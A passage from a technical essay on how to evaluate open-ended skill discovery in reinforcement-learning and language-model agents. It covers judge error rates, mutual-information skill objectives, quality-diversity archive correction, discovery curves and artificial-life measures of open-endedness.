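| Agent trained with the elaborate prompt | 12% | 40% |

When each agent is scored under its own prompt, the results are 10% and 40%, a difference of 30 points. The behaviour is identical within each row, so the differences of 24 and 28 points come from the labeller alone. The prompt is identical within each column, so the differences of 2 and 6 points come from behaviour. In this example, the labeller accounts for 24 to 28 of the 30 points.

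Two precautions make the control more reliable. The output of LMA3's relabeller is partly random, so the evaluator should relabel each episode several times under each prompt to see how much the shares vary by chance. The evaluator should also remove false descriptions, since elaborate ones may be wrong more often. LMA3's reward function can filter out some of them, but when Colas and colleagues checked it against human judgements of 100 trajectories, it accepted 9% of the failures and rejected 9% of the successes.

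Even a real difference in behaviour wouldn't show that the agent had learned general skills. LMA3 replays stored actions, so its skill for a general goal like "cook an ingredient" would be a recording of how to cook one particular ingredient.

### Goals written as programs

Writing goals in a formal language makes some of these properties easier to measure. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent games in a simulation of a child's bedroom, then translated 98 of the games into programs by hand. Each program specifies which types of object qualify, how many parts the game has, and how the parts relate in time, using operators such as "once", "hold" and "then". An evaluator can read generality, composition and extension over time from the program, but not prerequisite depth, which also depends on the room and its rules.

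Davidson and colleagues also counted the structures in these programs after replacing object names with a placeholder, so that "the agent holds a block" and "the agent holds a ball" became the same structure. They found 126 distinct structures. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while 63 appeared only once. The same method would work for an agent's goals, and the number of distinct structures would not rise if the agent only swapped one object for another.

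Goals can be compared more directly by running their programs on recorded behaviour. Davidson and colleagues had 382 recordings of people playing in the room. For pairs of human-made and computer-generated games, they checked which recordings fulfilled parts of both games and which fulfilled parts of only one. An evaluator could use this method to compare "tidy up" with "put the knife in the drawer". If the two programs accept exactly the same recordings, there is no evidence that "tidy up" is broader. It is broader if its program also accepts a recording in which the agent puts away a cookbook. The recordings have to be varied enough to include such cases, and some goals, such as Davidson and colleagues' example of wanting to do well in school, are hard to write as programs.

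Some newer systems write their goals or rewards as code from the start. In *InterEvolve* (2026), reward programs with several stages specify how a humanoid robot should move and handle objects. Each stage has a completion condition, and the program can require the robot to hold a state for some time or return to an earlier stage. The code therefore shows the number and order of stages explicitly. In *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL*, a language model writes goals as code for reward functions. The researchers measured the proportion of goals their agent could learn, not how abstract the goals were. Measuring both is useful because an agent gains no skill from an abstract goal it can't learn to reach.

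### Success on unseen cases

One can test generality directly by letting the agent practise with some members of a category and testing it on others. The Playground environment in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) allows this. Its 256 achievable goals combine going, grasping and growing with colours, object types and categories, as in "grow any red thing". The researchers divided these into training and test goals to study generalisation.

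For "cook an ingredient", the evaluator could let the agent practise with five of the seven ingredients and then test it with only the other two in the kitchen. The test should also include objects outside the category. An agent that grabs whatever is nearest will pass a test of "pick up a fruit" if the only object within reach is an apple, but it will sometimes fail if there is a knife next to the apple.

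*HERAKLES* tests two other forms of generalisation in a version of Crafter without monsters or hunger. In HERAKLES, a language model chooses among skills and a smaller network carries them out. The researchers compared it with BOSS, which chains skills; POAD, a language model that chooses single actions; and FuN, whose upper level sets subgoals in a learned code. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

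| Goal | HERAKLES | BOSS | POAD | FuN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood (practised) | 92% | 88% | 80% | 73% |
| Collect four woods (new) | 91% | 55% | 7% | 8% |
| Make a wood pickaxe (practised) | 47% | 37% | 75% | 11% |
| Make a wood sword (new) | 40% | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Collecting four woods tests whether the agent can repeat a known skill, a simple form of composition. The sword has the same prerequisites as the pickaxe and differs only in the final action. BOSS kept about as large a share of its pickaxe success on the sword as HERAKLES did, so the researchers' conclusion that the other methods fail to reuse their skills for the sword isn't true of BOSS. HERAKLES's success on the sword also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

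How an agent represents its goals can affect transfer too. *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks* compares geometric goals with goals built from predicates, which describe relations between objects. Skills transferred efficiently when agents combined predicate goals with a network that represented each object separately.

A more demanding test uses conditions that differ more and more from those the agent practised in. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that write control programs for robots and save useful routines in a library. With Claude Opus 5, programs succeeded 87.8% of the time on practised tasks with new starting positions, and 59.7% when the scene changed or the hardware had a fault. After the agent had explored the new scenes without instructions, its programs succeeded on new tasks 33.3% of the time in the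 same simulator and 28.7% in a different one. Reporting only the first figure would greatly overstate how general the skills were.

Wang and colleagues also froze one exploring agent's general-purpose program at four points and tested it on twelve scenes the agent had never explored. Success rose from 5.8% at the first point to 22.5% at the last. In this experiment, the program generalized mostly by reusing routines that already worked elsewhere. At the last point, it averaged 52% on unexplored tasks that needed only such routines, and 1% on tasks that needed a routine the agent had never got to work.

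### Reuse inside other skills

A system can build a large library of skills without reusing them. LEGO-Prover proves mathematical theorems and saves lemmas, or intermediate results, for later proofs. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) counts a lemma as reused N times if it appears in N + 1 solutions, and finds no evidence that LEGO-Prover directly reused any. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) had reached the same conclusion about LEGO-Prover and a second system, TroVE. The original evaluations had relied heavily on accuracy, which improved for reasons other than reuse.

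The robot agents reused their skills. Over the first half of SEAR's hardest set of tasks, three runs with Claude Opus 5 imported 202 distinct skills 660 times, or about 3.3 times each. When a bowl was wider than the gripper, the agent wrote a skill for gripping it by the rim, and 66 later programs imported that skill. The skills that carried over to another simulator were control routines such as grasping, not solutions to whole tasks.

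Import counts still don't show that a skill helped. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026), 43.3% of an agent's recorded skill calls on tasks in the image editor GIMP retrieved a skill it had created for a different task. The paper notes that the records don't show how much the skill influenced what the agent did next. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, also treats usage and usefulness as separate quantities.

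An agent may call a skill often because it keeps failing at it. Early in training, HERAKLES called "go to tree" about ten times per trajectory because it had not mastered the skill. Once it had learned more, it called "collect wood" instead. The evaluator should therefore count successful calls and record which larger goal each one served.

The best evidence comes from removing a skill and testing the goals that might depend on it. Cloos and colleagues deleted one technique, making extra cubes by throwing the rock hard, from an agent's notes. Without it, the average number of five-block towers the agent built fell from six to two, while its scores on three other goals did not change. The agent had therefore been using the technique as part of a larger task.

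Removing a whole library is a cruder test, but it can show that reuse is harmful. On SEAR's hardest set, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 46.9% of the time without a library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one that Claude Opus 5 wrote. GPT-5.6-sol's library held mostly recipes for locating objects. In the failures that Wang and colleagues inspected, the model kept reusing settings that came from earlier tasks and didn't suit the new scene.

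### Counting prerequisites

Prerequisite depth is easy to calculate when the environment's rules are known. A goal with no prerequisites has depth 0. For any other goal g,

depth(g) = 1 + the largest depth among its prerequisites.

HERAKLES's version of Crafter has 17 goals with stated requirements. "Go to tree" has depth 0, "collect wood" 1, "place table" 2, "go to table" 3 and "make wood pickaxe" 4. "Collect diamond" has depth 9. Depth differs from the total number of prerequisites because some goals, such as making an iron pickaxe, need several separate chains. Collecting a diamond requires all 16 other goals, but its longest chain of prerequisites contains only nine.

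This measure can distinguish agents that have learned only simple skills from those that have built on them. When the HERAKLES researchers inspected the agents' skills by hand, the most complex one they found was placing a table (depth 2) for BOSS and making a stone pickaxe (depth 6) for HERAKLES. But BOSS also made a wood pickaxe (depth 4) in 37% of their tests, so the gap may be smaller than the inspection suggests.

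A goal's depth depends on how finely the list of goals divides the task. Without the seven "go to" goals, the diamond's depth would be 7 instead of 9, so comparing agents requires using the same list for each. The length of an agent's own plan is not a reliable substitute for depth. As HERAKLES improves, it replaces several calls with a single call to a larger skill, so its plan for the pickaxe gets shorter while the pickaxe's depth stays at 4.

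When agents invent their own goals, the evaluator isn't given a list of each goal's prerequisites, but can estimate one from stored trajectories. If every trajectory that achieves goal B achieves goal A first, A may be a prerequisite of B, or the agent may just do A first out of habit. For example, an agent might always open the fridge before slicing an apple that was already on the counter. The evaluator can test this by locking the fridge and checking whether the agent, or any other policy, can still slice the apple.

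## Checking that counted skills are distinct and repeatable

Even a careful count of kinds of skills can include some that barely differ and others that the agent performed only once by luck, or never performed. An evaluator can test for both problems, but the usual test for distinctness has a serious limitation.

### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Many agents learn skills without describing any goals. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a code z at random and gives it to the policy as an extra input. Training is meant to make the policy behave differently for each code. The designer chooses the number of codes, so counting them does not measure what the agent learned.

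The standard way to make the behaviours differ is to maximise the mutual information between the code Z and the states S that the agent visits:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S).

The designer usually fixes how often each code comes up, which makes H(Z) a constant, so training can only reduce H(Z|S).

Computing H(Z|S) exactly would require the true probability of each code given each state, which nobody knows. The usual substitute is a *discriminator*, a network q(z|s) that looks at a state and guesses the code. It gives a lower bound:

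I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s)] − E[log p(z)],

where E stands for the average over the agent's behaviour and p(z) is the probability of drawing code z. A poor discriminator therefore makes the skills look less distinct than they are. This holds only for fresh runs, because a discriminator can memorise the ones it trained on.

The agent's reward in each state is log q(z|s) − log p(z). With ten equally likely codes, the reward is 0 if the discriminator gives the right code a probability of 0.1, which is no better than chance. At 0.9, the reward is ln 0.9 + ln 10, or about 2.20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The maximum is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, when the discriminator gives the right code a probability of 1. The exponential of the reward gives an effective number of distinguishable skills, which is 1, 9 and 10 in these three cases.

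The discriminator does not measure how far apart the skills are, even if it can distinguish positions perfectly and each of the ten skills ends in exactly the same spot every time.

| Where the ten skills end | Uncertainty left about the code | Mutual information | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten spots a millimetre apart | 0 | 2.30 nats | 10 |
| Ten spots a kilometre apart | 0 | 2.30 nats | 10 |
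| Five spots, two skills at each | 0.69 nats | 1.61 nats | 5 |
| One spot | 2.30 nats | 0 | 1 |

Ten skills that end a millimetre apart get the highest possible score. If their end positions varied by several millimetres from run to run, these skills would overlap and their score would drop, while the skills a kilometre apart would keep theirs. Distance therefore matters only relative to the variation between runs of the same skill. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, state the general rule: I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z) for any invertible function f, such as one that stretches a map a millionfold.

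### Robots that learn to pose

Agents trained on this reward often do learn skills that differ only slightly, and researchers have offered two explanations. Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, attribute this to how these methods estimate mutual information during training. They show that with N skills, an agent can earn up to log N in a state it already knows, but 0 in a state it has never visited. In a new state, the discriminator has no information about the code, so q(z|s) equals p(z) and the two terms of the reward cancel. An agent with ten skills can therefore lose up to 2.30 nats of reward per step by leaving the states it knows.

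They tested two standard versions of the method in a simulated maze with narrow openings between its rooms. Most of the skills only visited different parts of the starting room. Together, the skills reached no areas that an untrained policy with random weights didn't also reach.

Campos and colleagues' own method keeps the mutual information objective but separates exploration from skill learning. It gathers states from all over the maze, assigns a code to each region, and then trains a policy to reach the region for each code. The resulting skills covered the maze much better. However, the exploration algorithm they used could not get through this maze's narrow openings, so they had to supply the states themselves. In a simpler maze, the method worked without this help. Mutual information is therefore compatible with wide coverage if a separate process handles exploration.

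Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, blame the objective itself, because small movements are enough to maximise it. They trained simulated robots with DIAYN, which uses a discriminator as described above, and DADS, which predicts the next state from the current state and the code. The four-legged Ant learned to hold different postures on the spot. For both Ant and HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, the average difference between the first and last states was smaller after training than under a random policy. A robot that stays still is more predictable, which makes its code easier to guess.

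More training made this worse. When used to teach HalfCheetah to jump hurdles, skills learned over two million episodes worked less well than skills learned over half a million.

One common workaround is to show the discriminator only the robot's position on the ground. The robot then learns to walk in different directions, but the reward no longer encourages behaviours that leave its position unchanged, such as turning on the spot. Researchers therefore face the problem of choosing a descriptor again.

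### Rewarding distance

Park and colleagues' own method, LSD, rewards distance directly. It learns a function φ that places every state on a map, and maximises

(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

Here s₀ and s_T are the first and last states, and z is a direction on the map. The product is large when the agent moves a long way in that direction. The constraint stops the map from exaggerating distances, so a large product requires a large change in the actual state. Skills that end a millimetre apart would score almost nothing. In 200 random runs, LSD's skills covered more ground than those of any compared method, including methods whose discriminators were given only position.

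LSD also works with a fixed number of codes. With sixteen codes, Ant learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, three poses and two flips, according to the researchers' labels. If those four labels define the kinds, the effective number of kinds is about 3.7. A perfect discriminator could still tell all sixteen skills apart, so it would be correct to count either sixteen distinct skills or about 3.7 effective kinds.

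Ordinary distance has its own weakness, since it counts every coordinate equally. Park, Lee and colleagues show this with a simulated robot arm at a table with an object on it. DIAYN and LSD both learned to move the gripper in many directions but ignored the object. The arm moved objects in the earlier LSD experiments only because the researchers had restricted the method to the object's coordinates.

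The newer method, CSD, replaces ordinary distance with a measure of how unusual a change is under the agent's current skills, roughly −log p(s′|s). As moving the gripper becomes routine, it counts for less, and moving the object counts for more. The arm then learned to push the object in various directions, although nobody had specified that the object mattered.

When the agent sees only camera images, the pixel distance between two states means little. *METRA* therefore uses *temporal distance*, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. It maps states to points so that two states one step apart are at most one unit apart. A skill that ends at a temporal distance of 150 from the start can therefore earn a reward of up to 150, while one that ends a single step away can earn at most 1. Of the methods compared, only METRA learned from images alone to make a simulated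 four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid walk or run in varied ways.

The temporal distance between two states can differ by direction, and METRA's map can place them no farther apart than the shorter distance. If a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 100 steps to climb back, the top and bottom are at most one unit apart on the map. According to the paper, this matters little in its test environments, where most movements are easy to reverse.

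### The objection about speed

An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, so an agent rewarded for distance gets the most reward by travelling as fast as it can. Walking north and running north share a code because they have the same direction on the map, and running gets more reward. The LSD paper acknowledges that its continuous skills are mainly ones that "move as far as possible".

This is a practical problem for real robots. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot in simulation and then ran its skills on the real machine. They report that many methods for learning skills without a task, not only distance-based ones, tend to produce behaviour too aggressive or unsafe for hardware. Their system begins with METRA's reward and gradually switches to one in which the length of the code sets the speed. It also separately rewards a safe,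 stable posture.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization*, make a related criticism, that METRA struggles to separate similar skills because it ignores the length of the code. They treat the code as a target point on a bounded map, and the reward for each step is how much closer the agent gets:

‖z − φ(s)‖ − ‖z − φ(s′)‖.

Running past the target loses reward, so a nearby target and a distant one in the same direction can become two different skills.

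The objection applies less to versions with a fixed number of codes. With such codes, METRA learned a backflip and a static pose as well as running. Cathomen and colleagues also found that the best reward depends on which part of the robot's state is changing. METRA gave better coverage of the robot's position, which has no natural limit, while DIAYN was better suited to its orientation, which is bounded. Rewarding an agent for going further helps little when all possible outcomes lie within a small range.

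### Can mutual information do as well?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA's success doesn't require abandoning mutual information skill learning (MISL). They show mathematically that learning METRA's map is approximately equivalent to maximising a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and a pair of successive states. They then built a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which learns the map by maximising such a bound directly.

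The comparison of CSF with METRA used six tasks, with ten training runs each. Coverage is the number of distinct positions visited, except in the kitchen, where it is the number of preset tasks completed. The goal-reaching score is the share of time the agent spends at a requested goal.

| Task | CSF's coverage compared with METRA's | CSF's goal-reaching compared with METRA's |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | About equal | Better |
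| HalfCheetah | About equal | About equal |
| Humanoid, from images | About equal | Slightly worse |
| Quadruped, from images | Worse | Slightly worse |
| Kitchen, from images | About equal | Slightly worse |
| Robobin (an arm moving objects), from images | Much better | About equal |

CSF therefore recovers comparable coverage overall, but its reward is only part of a lower bound on mutual information. The full bound rewards the agent for moving in the direction of its own code and penalises movements that would also fit other codes. Like METRA, CSF drops the penalty when it trains the policy, because Zheng and colleagues think the penalty discourages exploration. When they put it back, so that the agent maximised the full bound, CSF failed to discover skills on Ant. Three other ways of scoring how well a movement fits a code also failed badly.

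The reply explains why METRA works and shows that a method built from mutual information can explore widely. It does not make mutual information a good measure of results, because ten skills whose outcomes are a millimetre apart still score 2.30 nats. An evaluator who reports mutual information should also report how far apart the skills' outcomes are, in units a reader can judge.

### Lucky discoveries

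A skill also has to work more than once. Suppose a policy enters a rare cell of a grid in 1% of its runs. The chance that it enters the cell at least once is 63% after 100 runs and 99.996% after 1,000. A coverage measure that counts every cell reached at least once will therefore almost surely count this one after 1,000 runs, even though the policy doesn't reach it reliably.

Quality-diversity algorithms make this problem worse because they select for luck. The most widely used one, MAP-Elites, normally tests a new solution only once before deciding whether to add it to the *archive*, which stores the best solution found for each cell. If 1,000 policies each have a 1% chance of landing in a particular cell, about ten will land there, and the archive will keep whichever scored best on its one run. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, explain that archives built this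 way can consist mostly of lucky solutions.

The remedy is to rerun every solution in the finished archive many times and build a *corrected archive* from the average results. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls uncorrected archives "illusory" and reports only corrected results. The algorithm does not use the extra runs, which serve only for evaluation.

Flageat, Allard and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much archives shrink. Their Ant robot had to learn to reach as many final positions as possible on a grid of 10,000 cells, with some randomness in each run. They ran each solution 50 more times and calculated

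coverage loss = (original coverage − corrected coverage) / original coverage.

For MAP-Elites and a close variant, the loss reached 80%. At that rate, an archive that appeared to fill 5,000 cells would fill only 1,000 after correction. The quality-diversity score fell by as much.

The solutions' average final positions must have bunched together in a much smaller part of the grid, because random movement between cells can't explain a loss this large. If every cell were full and each solution then moved to a random cell, only about 37% of the cells would end up empty.

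Solutions from a purely random search were more reproducible when re-evaluated, because random search doesn't favour lucky results. But it also found far fewer solutions, so reproducibility alone doesn't show that a search worked well. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) sensibly reports both the loss in quality-diversity score, as an estimate of how reproducible solutions are, and the corrected score.

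Averages can also be misleading. If a robot walks ten metres left in half its runs and ten metres right in the other half, its average final position is the starting point, where it never ends up. The corrected archive would still credit it with that cell. Flageat and Cully use the median of 512 runs instead of the mean of 50, which reduces the influence of outliers but doesn't solve the problem of an even split.

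They therefore treat reproducibility as a separate question from average performance. A robot that hops on one leg may fall whenever that leg starts in a high position, while a robot that uses both legs equally is less affected. One algorithm they review, Adaptive-Sampling, discards a solution if too many of its runs land outside its main cell. An evaluator can apply the same idea by reporting the share of new runs that land in the cell the agent assigned to the skill.

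### When a language model is the judge

Goals in ordinary language may have no grid cell to check, and researchers often use another model to judge whether the agent succeeded, as LMA3 does. Colas and colleagues tested how well each trained agent had mastered three sets of 200 goals: one drawn from all the goals the agent had found, one from goals only it had found, and one from goals only other agents had found. They judged these tests with the same language model that they had used to accept goals during training.

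LMA3 replays stored actions in an unchanging kitchen, so chance doesn't affect the result when it repeats one of its own goals. A failure on such a goal points to a labelling mistake. For example, the relabeller may have marked success too early, so the replay stops before the agent has finished. These tests therefore check the labels more than the agent's skill.

The judge's mistakes also distort the test scores. Its false positive and false negative rates are both 9%, so an agent that mastered every goal would score about 91%, and one that mastered none would score about 9%.

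How much these errors affect a count of goals depends on how many of the candidate goals the agent really achieved. The table applies the same error rates to 1,000 candidates.

| Truly achieved | Correctly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Share of accepted goals that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 510 | 40 | 7% |
| 200 | 182 | 72 | 28% |
| 50 | 46 | 86 | 65% |

The top row has the same proportion of successes to failures as the 100 human-labelled trajectories used to estimate the judge's error rates (56 successes and 44 failures), and the judge looks reliable there. If only 200 of the 1,000 goals were truly achieved, the same error rates would mean that about 28% of the goals the judge accepted had not been achieved.

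The 9% error rate is uncertain because it comes from only four trajectories out of 44 failures. The true rate of false acceptance could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. If 200 goals were truly achieved, about 15% to 48% of the accepted goals would be false.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse, just as repeated visits to a rare cell do. Suppose an agent tries a goal 20 times and always fails. If the judge's mistakes were independent, there would be an 85% chance that it accepted at least one failure, which is enough to put the goal on the list. In practice, a judge may repeat a mistake on one goal and never make it on another, so the true chance will vary between goals.

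LMA3 also keeps only the shortest sequence of actions accepted for each goal. This rule can favour mistakes over real skills, as an archive does when it keeps lucky solutions. For example, if LMA3 has a correct recording of slicing and frying a potato, and the judge later wrongly accepts an episode in which the agent only sliced the potato, the shorter recording replaces the correct one.

### Re-running, auditing and recounting

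An evaluator can correct for most of these errors after training. The first step is to freeze the policy and rerun every claimed skill, perhaps 20 times, with new random seeds. If the environment has no randomness, the evaluator has to vary the starting state instead, or all 20 runs will be identical. Some runs should also switch to the skill partway through an episode, because Cathomen and colleagues found that robots trained with one code per episode tend to "lock in" to it and ignore a later change. Such a robot can perform each skill from the start of an episode but can't switch to it midway.

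Success needs a definition before these runs begin. Zheng and colleagues measure how long an agent stays at its goal, because an agent can reach a goal and then overshoot it. Requiring the agent to stay makes sense for "stand by the door" but not for "jump over the hurdle".

The evaluator also needs a threshold for the success rate. Requiring at least one success in 20 runs is too lenient, because a skill that works 1% of the time would have an 18% chance of passing. If the threshold is at least 16 successes in 20, a skill that works half the time has only a 0.6% chance of passing, while one that works 95% of the time almost always passes. The right threshold depends on the purpose, so it helps to plot how many skills remain as the threshold rises. Flageat and colleagues draw a similar curve, called an archive profile, for the number of solutions above each level of performance.

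If a model judges success, people should judge a random sample of the same goals without seeing the model's verdicts. The sample should come from the pool of goals used for the count and include both accepted and rejected goals. If people check 200 accepted goals and find that 28% were wrongly accepted, the margin of error on that rate is about six percentage points. Where the environment records the relevant facts, such as whether the knife is in the drawer, a short program is a better judge than a language model.

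Once the audit has measured the error rates, the evaluator can estimate the true number of achieved goals:

estimated number = (A − f × n) / (1 − f − m),

where n is the number of candidates, A the number the judge accepted, f the rate of false acceptance and m the rate of missed successes. With 254 of 1,000 goals accepted and both rates at 9%, the estimate is (254 − 90) / 0.82 = 200. The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify the false goals, so any goal that supports a particular claim still needs its own check.

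The recount should include only skills that passed, and should merge those whose outcomes fall within the tolerance chosen at the start. Ten skills with outcomes a millimetre apart then count as one, even if the discriminator can distinguish them. The remaining skills can be grouped into kinds as before. The original count should be published next to the corrected one to show how many skills were removed, since the corrections can change which agent has more. If the checks remove 80% of one agent's 500 skills and 10% of another's 150, the first has 100 confirmed skills and the second has 135.

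## Tracking whether new kinds keep appearing

Two agents may each have 40 confirmed kinds of skill, even though one found its last new kind in the first hour and the other is still finding more. The total doesn't distinguish them, so the evaluator also needs to know when each kind first appeared.

### Discovery curves

A *discovery curve* plots the cumulative number of kinds against experience. The evaluator reads the log in order and raises the curve by one whenever a confirmed achievement is of a new kind. The curve never falls, and its slope is the current rate of discovery.

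Suppose agent A has found 40 kinds after a million environment steps, the last of them at step 300,000. Agent B has found 30 but still finds a new one every 50,000 steps. A is ahead now, but B would catch up after another 500,000 steps if it kept the same pace. The evaluator should therefore report the recent rate of discovery as well as the total.

Curves are comparable only over the same number of steps, so the evaluator should cut the longer run to the length of the shorter one. Dividing kinds by steps doesn't correct for length, because discovery usually slows down. An agent that finds 20 kinds in its first 100,000 steps and 20 more in the next 900,000 averages 4 kinds per 100,000 steps over the whole run, but 20 if the evaluator stops after the first 100,000. If one agent needs far more computing per step than another, it's worth also plotting the curves against computing time.

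Averages can hide what happens in individual runs. If five runs stall and then jump at different times, their average rises smoothly, so the plot should show each run too.

A rising curve also doesn't prove that the agent is still learning, because a policy that never changes can keep showing new kinds of behaviour for a long time. Suppose such a policy can produce 100 rare kinds, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per episode. On average, it will have shown about 10 of them after 1,000 episodes, 63 after 10,000 and 86 after 20,000.

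### The chance that the next achievement is new

The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns a log into a probability of discovery:

P(next achievement is of a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of logged achievements and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If 12 of 1,000 logged achievements belong to kinds seen once, the next achievement is new with probability about 1.2%. Over the next 100 achievements, the agent should find about one new kind.

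To see why this works, suppose kind i has probability pᵢ each time. The chance that it appears exactly once in n achievements is n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n leaves

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Each term is the chance that kind i is missing from the first n − 1 achievements and then appears as the nth. The sum is therefore the chance that the nth achievement was new, which is almost the same as the chance that the next one will be. The evaluator doesn't need to know which kinds the agent has missed, or how many there are.

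The estimate is rough because it is based on only 12 kinds, and a repeat of the same run could easily give 8 or 16. It is also sensitive to labelling mistakes, because a misread description often produces a kind that appears once. If 5 of the 12 were mistakes, the estimate would fall to 0.7%.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes every achievement is an independent draw from one fixed set of probabilities, whereas a learning agent changes those probabilities. For example, a kitchen agent that hasn't learned to open the fridge might repeat every kind it knows dozens of times, so f₁ and the estimate are both 0. Once it learns to, several new kinds may follow within an hour.

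The order in which an agent practises can make the estimate too high or too low. If there are 100 possible kinds and an agent achieves each exactly once, the estimate is 100% even though nothing is left to find. If an agent practises each new kind 20 times before moving on, it has found 50 kinds after 1,000 achievements. None of them appears only once, so the estimate is 0, even though 5% of its achievements so far were of a new kind.

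To estimate how often the current policy would produce new kinds if it ran for longer, the evaluator can freeze it, run it for 500 separate episodes, resetting the environment each time, and count the kinds that appear in exactly one episode. If there are 10, the next episode should contain about 10/500, or 0.02, new kinds, which means about one new kind every 50 episodes. This estimate doesn't cover what the agent would find by learning more. To track that, the evaluator can repeat the procedure at several points in training and check whether later policies produce kinds that earlier ones didn't.

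### How artificial life separates innovation from noise

Artificial-life researchers face the same difficulty, because random mutation constantly produces new organisms, most of which soon die out. They have no standard measure of open-endedness, as *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) points out, but they have several ways of deciding which novelties to count.

*Evolutionary activity statistics*, devised by Mark Bedau and Norman Packard, give each type of organism a counter that rises as long as the type survives, so successful types build up high counts. From these counters, researchers calculate the diversity of types, the total and average activity, and the *new activity*, which comes from types whose counts have only recently passed a threshold.

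The threshold comes from a *neutral shadow run*. This second simulation has the same mutation rate and timing of births and deaths as the real run, but the organisms that reproduce and die are chosen at random. A type can spread in the shadow run by luck but not by being better adapted. If hardly any type in the shadow run survives for more than 50 generations, types that last longer in the real run probably do so because they are better adapted. The two populations become less alike over time, which makes the comparison less fair, so some researchers regularly reset the shadow run to a copy of the real population.

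Under this scheme, a statistic is "unbounded" if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time. By this strict rule, if the number of types grew with the square root of time, reaching 1,000 after a million steps and 2,000 after four million, it would count as bounded even though it would grow forever. Every run is finite, so in practice researchers judge by the trend.

Channon's *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* reports that a simulated world called Geb was the first artificial-life system to pass as open-ended on these measures, and the only one to pass a stricter version. Channon then tested whether the organisms' maximum complexity kept increasing when he enlarged the world and raised the limit on neurons per organism. The same approach is useful for agents that explore. If a discovery curve flattens in a kitchen with seven ingredients,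 the evaluator can repeat the run in a larger kitchen. If the curve then rises further, the small kitchen was at least partly limiting discovery.

*Persistence filters* don't need a second simulation. The researcher records the full family tree and counts an organism only if it still has living descendants after a set number of generations. That number affects the result, and the researcher can't apply the filter to organisms from the end of the run, because it's too early to know which will have lasting descendants.

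A newer set of measures, MODES (Measurements of Open-Ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems), applies such a filter and then tracks four quantities. *Change* is the number of surviving types that were absent at the previous check, and *novelty* is the number that had never appeared before. *Diversity* is the entropy of the surviving types, and *complexity* is the complexity of the most complex surviving type. The distinction between change and novelty matters for exploring agents because an agent that alternates between building towers and drawing figures from one check to the next shows change every time but no novelty after the first two checks.

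*Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) describes a test procedure that combines measures of adaptive novelty, accumulated adaptive success, diversity and complexity, and classifies a system by the trend in each.

### A shadow run for a learning agent

A shadow run removes selection and changes nothing else. The equivalent for a reinforcement learning agent would remove the effect of experience on behaviour while keeping the environment, budget and labelling method the same.

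An agent that takes random actions is the easiest control, but it differs from the real agent in too many ways. If it never gets through the first door, for example, outperforming it shows little. A closer match is an agent that receives the same intrinsic rewards, shuffled randomly across trajectories. Its policy still changes, but not towards the behaviour that earned them. For agents that store their experience as text, like the ones on the simulated island, the evaluator could delete the notes every hour, which would remove the accumulated experience but leave the language model unchanged.

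Resetting helps here as well. At the start of each stretch of training, the evaluator copies the current policy, freezes the copy and gives it the same number of steps as the learner. Both start with the same list of kinds already found. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Stretch of training | New kinds, learner | New kinds, frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| First million steps | 30 | 12 |
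| Second million | 14 | 8 |
| Third million | 7 | 7 |

The learner is still finding new kinds in the third million steps, but the frozen copy finds just as many. By then, learning adds nothing to the count, and the new kinds are probably rare behaviours the policy could already produce.

Evaluators can also apply a simple equivalent of a persistence filter by counting a kind only if the agent can still perform it 100,000 steps later. They should ask the agent to perform the skill instead of waiting for it to recur, since a curious agent may stop doing something it has mastered.

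### ANNECS

Some systems create new environments as well as new behaviour, so the list of possible achievements grows during the run. One of the best known is POET, introduced in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019). It keeps a population of obstacle courses, each paired with an agent that learns to cross it on two legs. POET makes new courses by randomly changing those whose agents do well, discards the new ones that are too easy or too hard, and adds the most novel of the rest. It also regularly tests agents on one another's courses and replaces a course's agent when another does better.

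Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, proposed a measure of progress for such systems, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A new environment counts if it meets two conditions:

- It is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents the run has produced so far, including those in the archive.
- The system later solves it.

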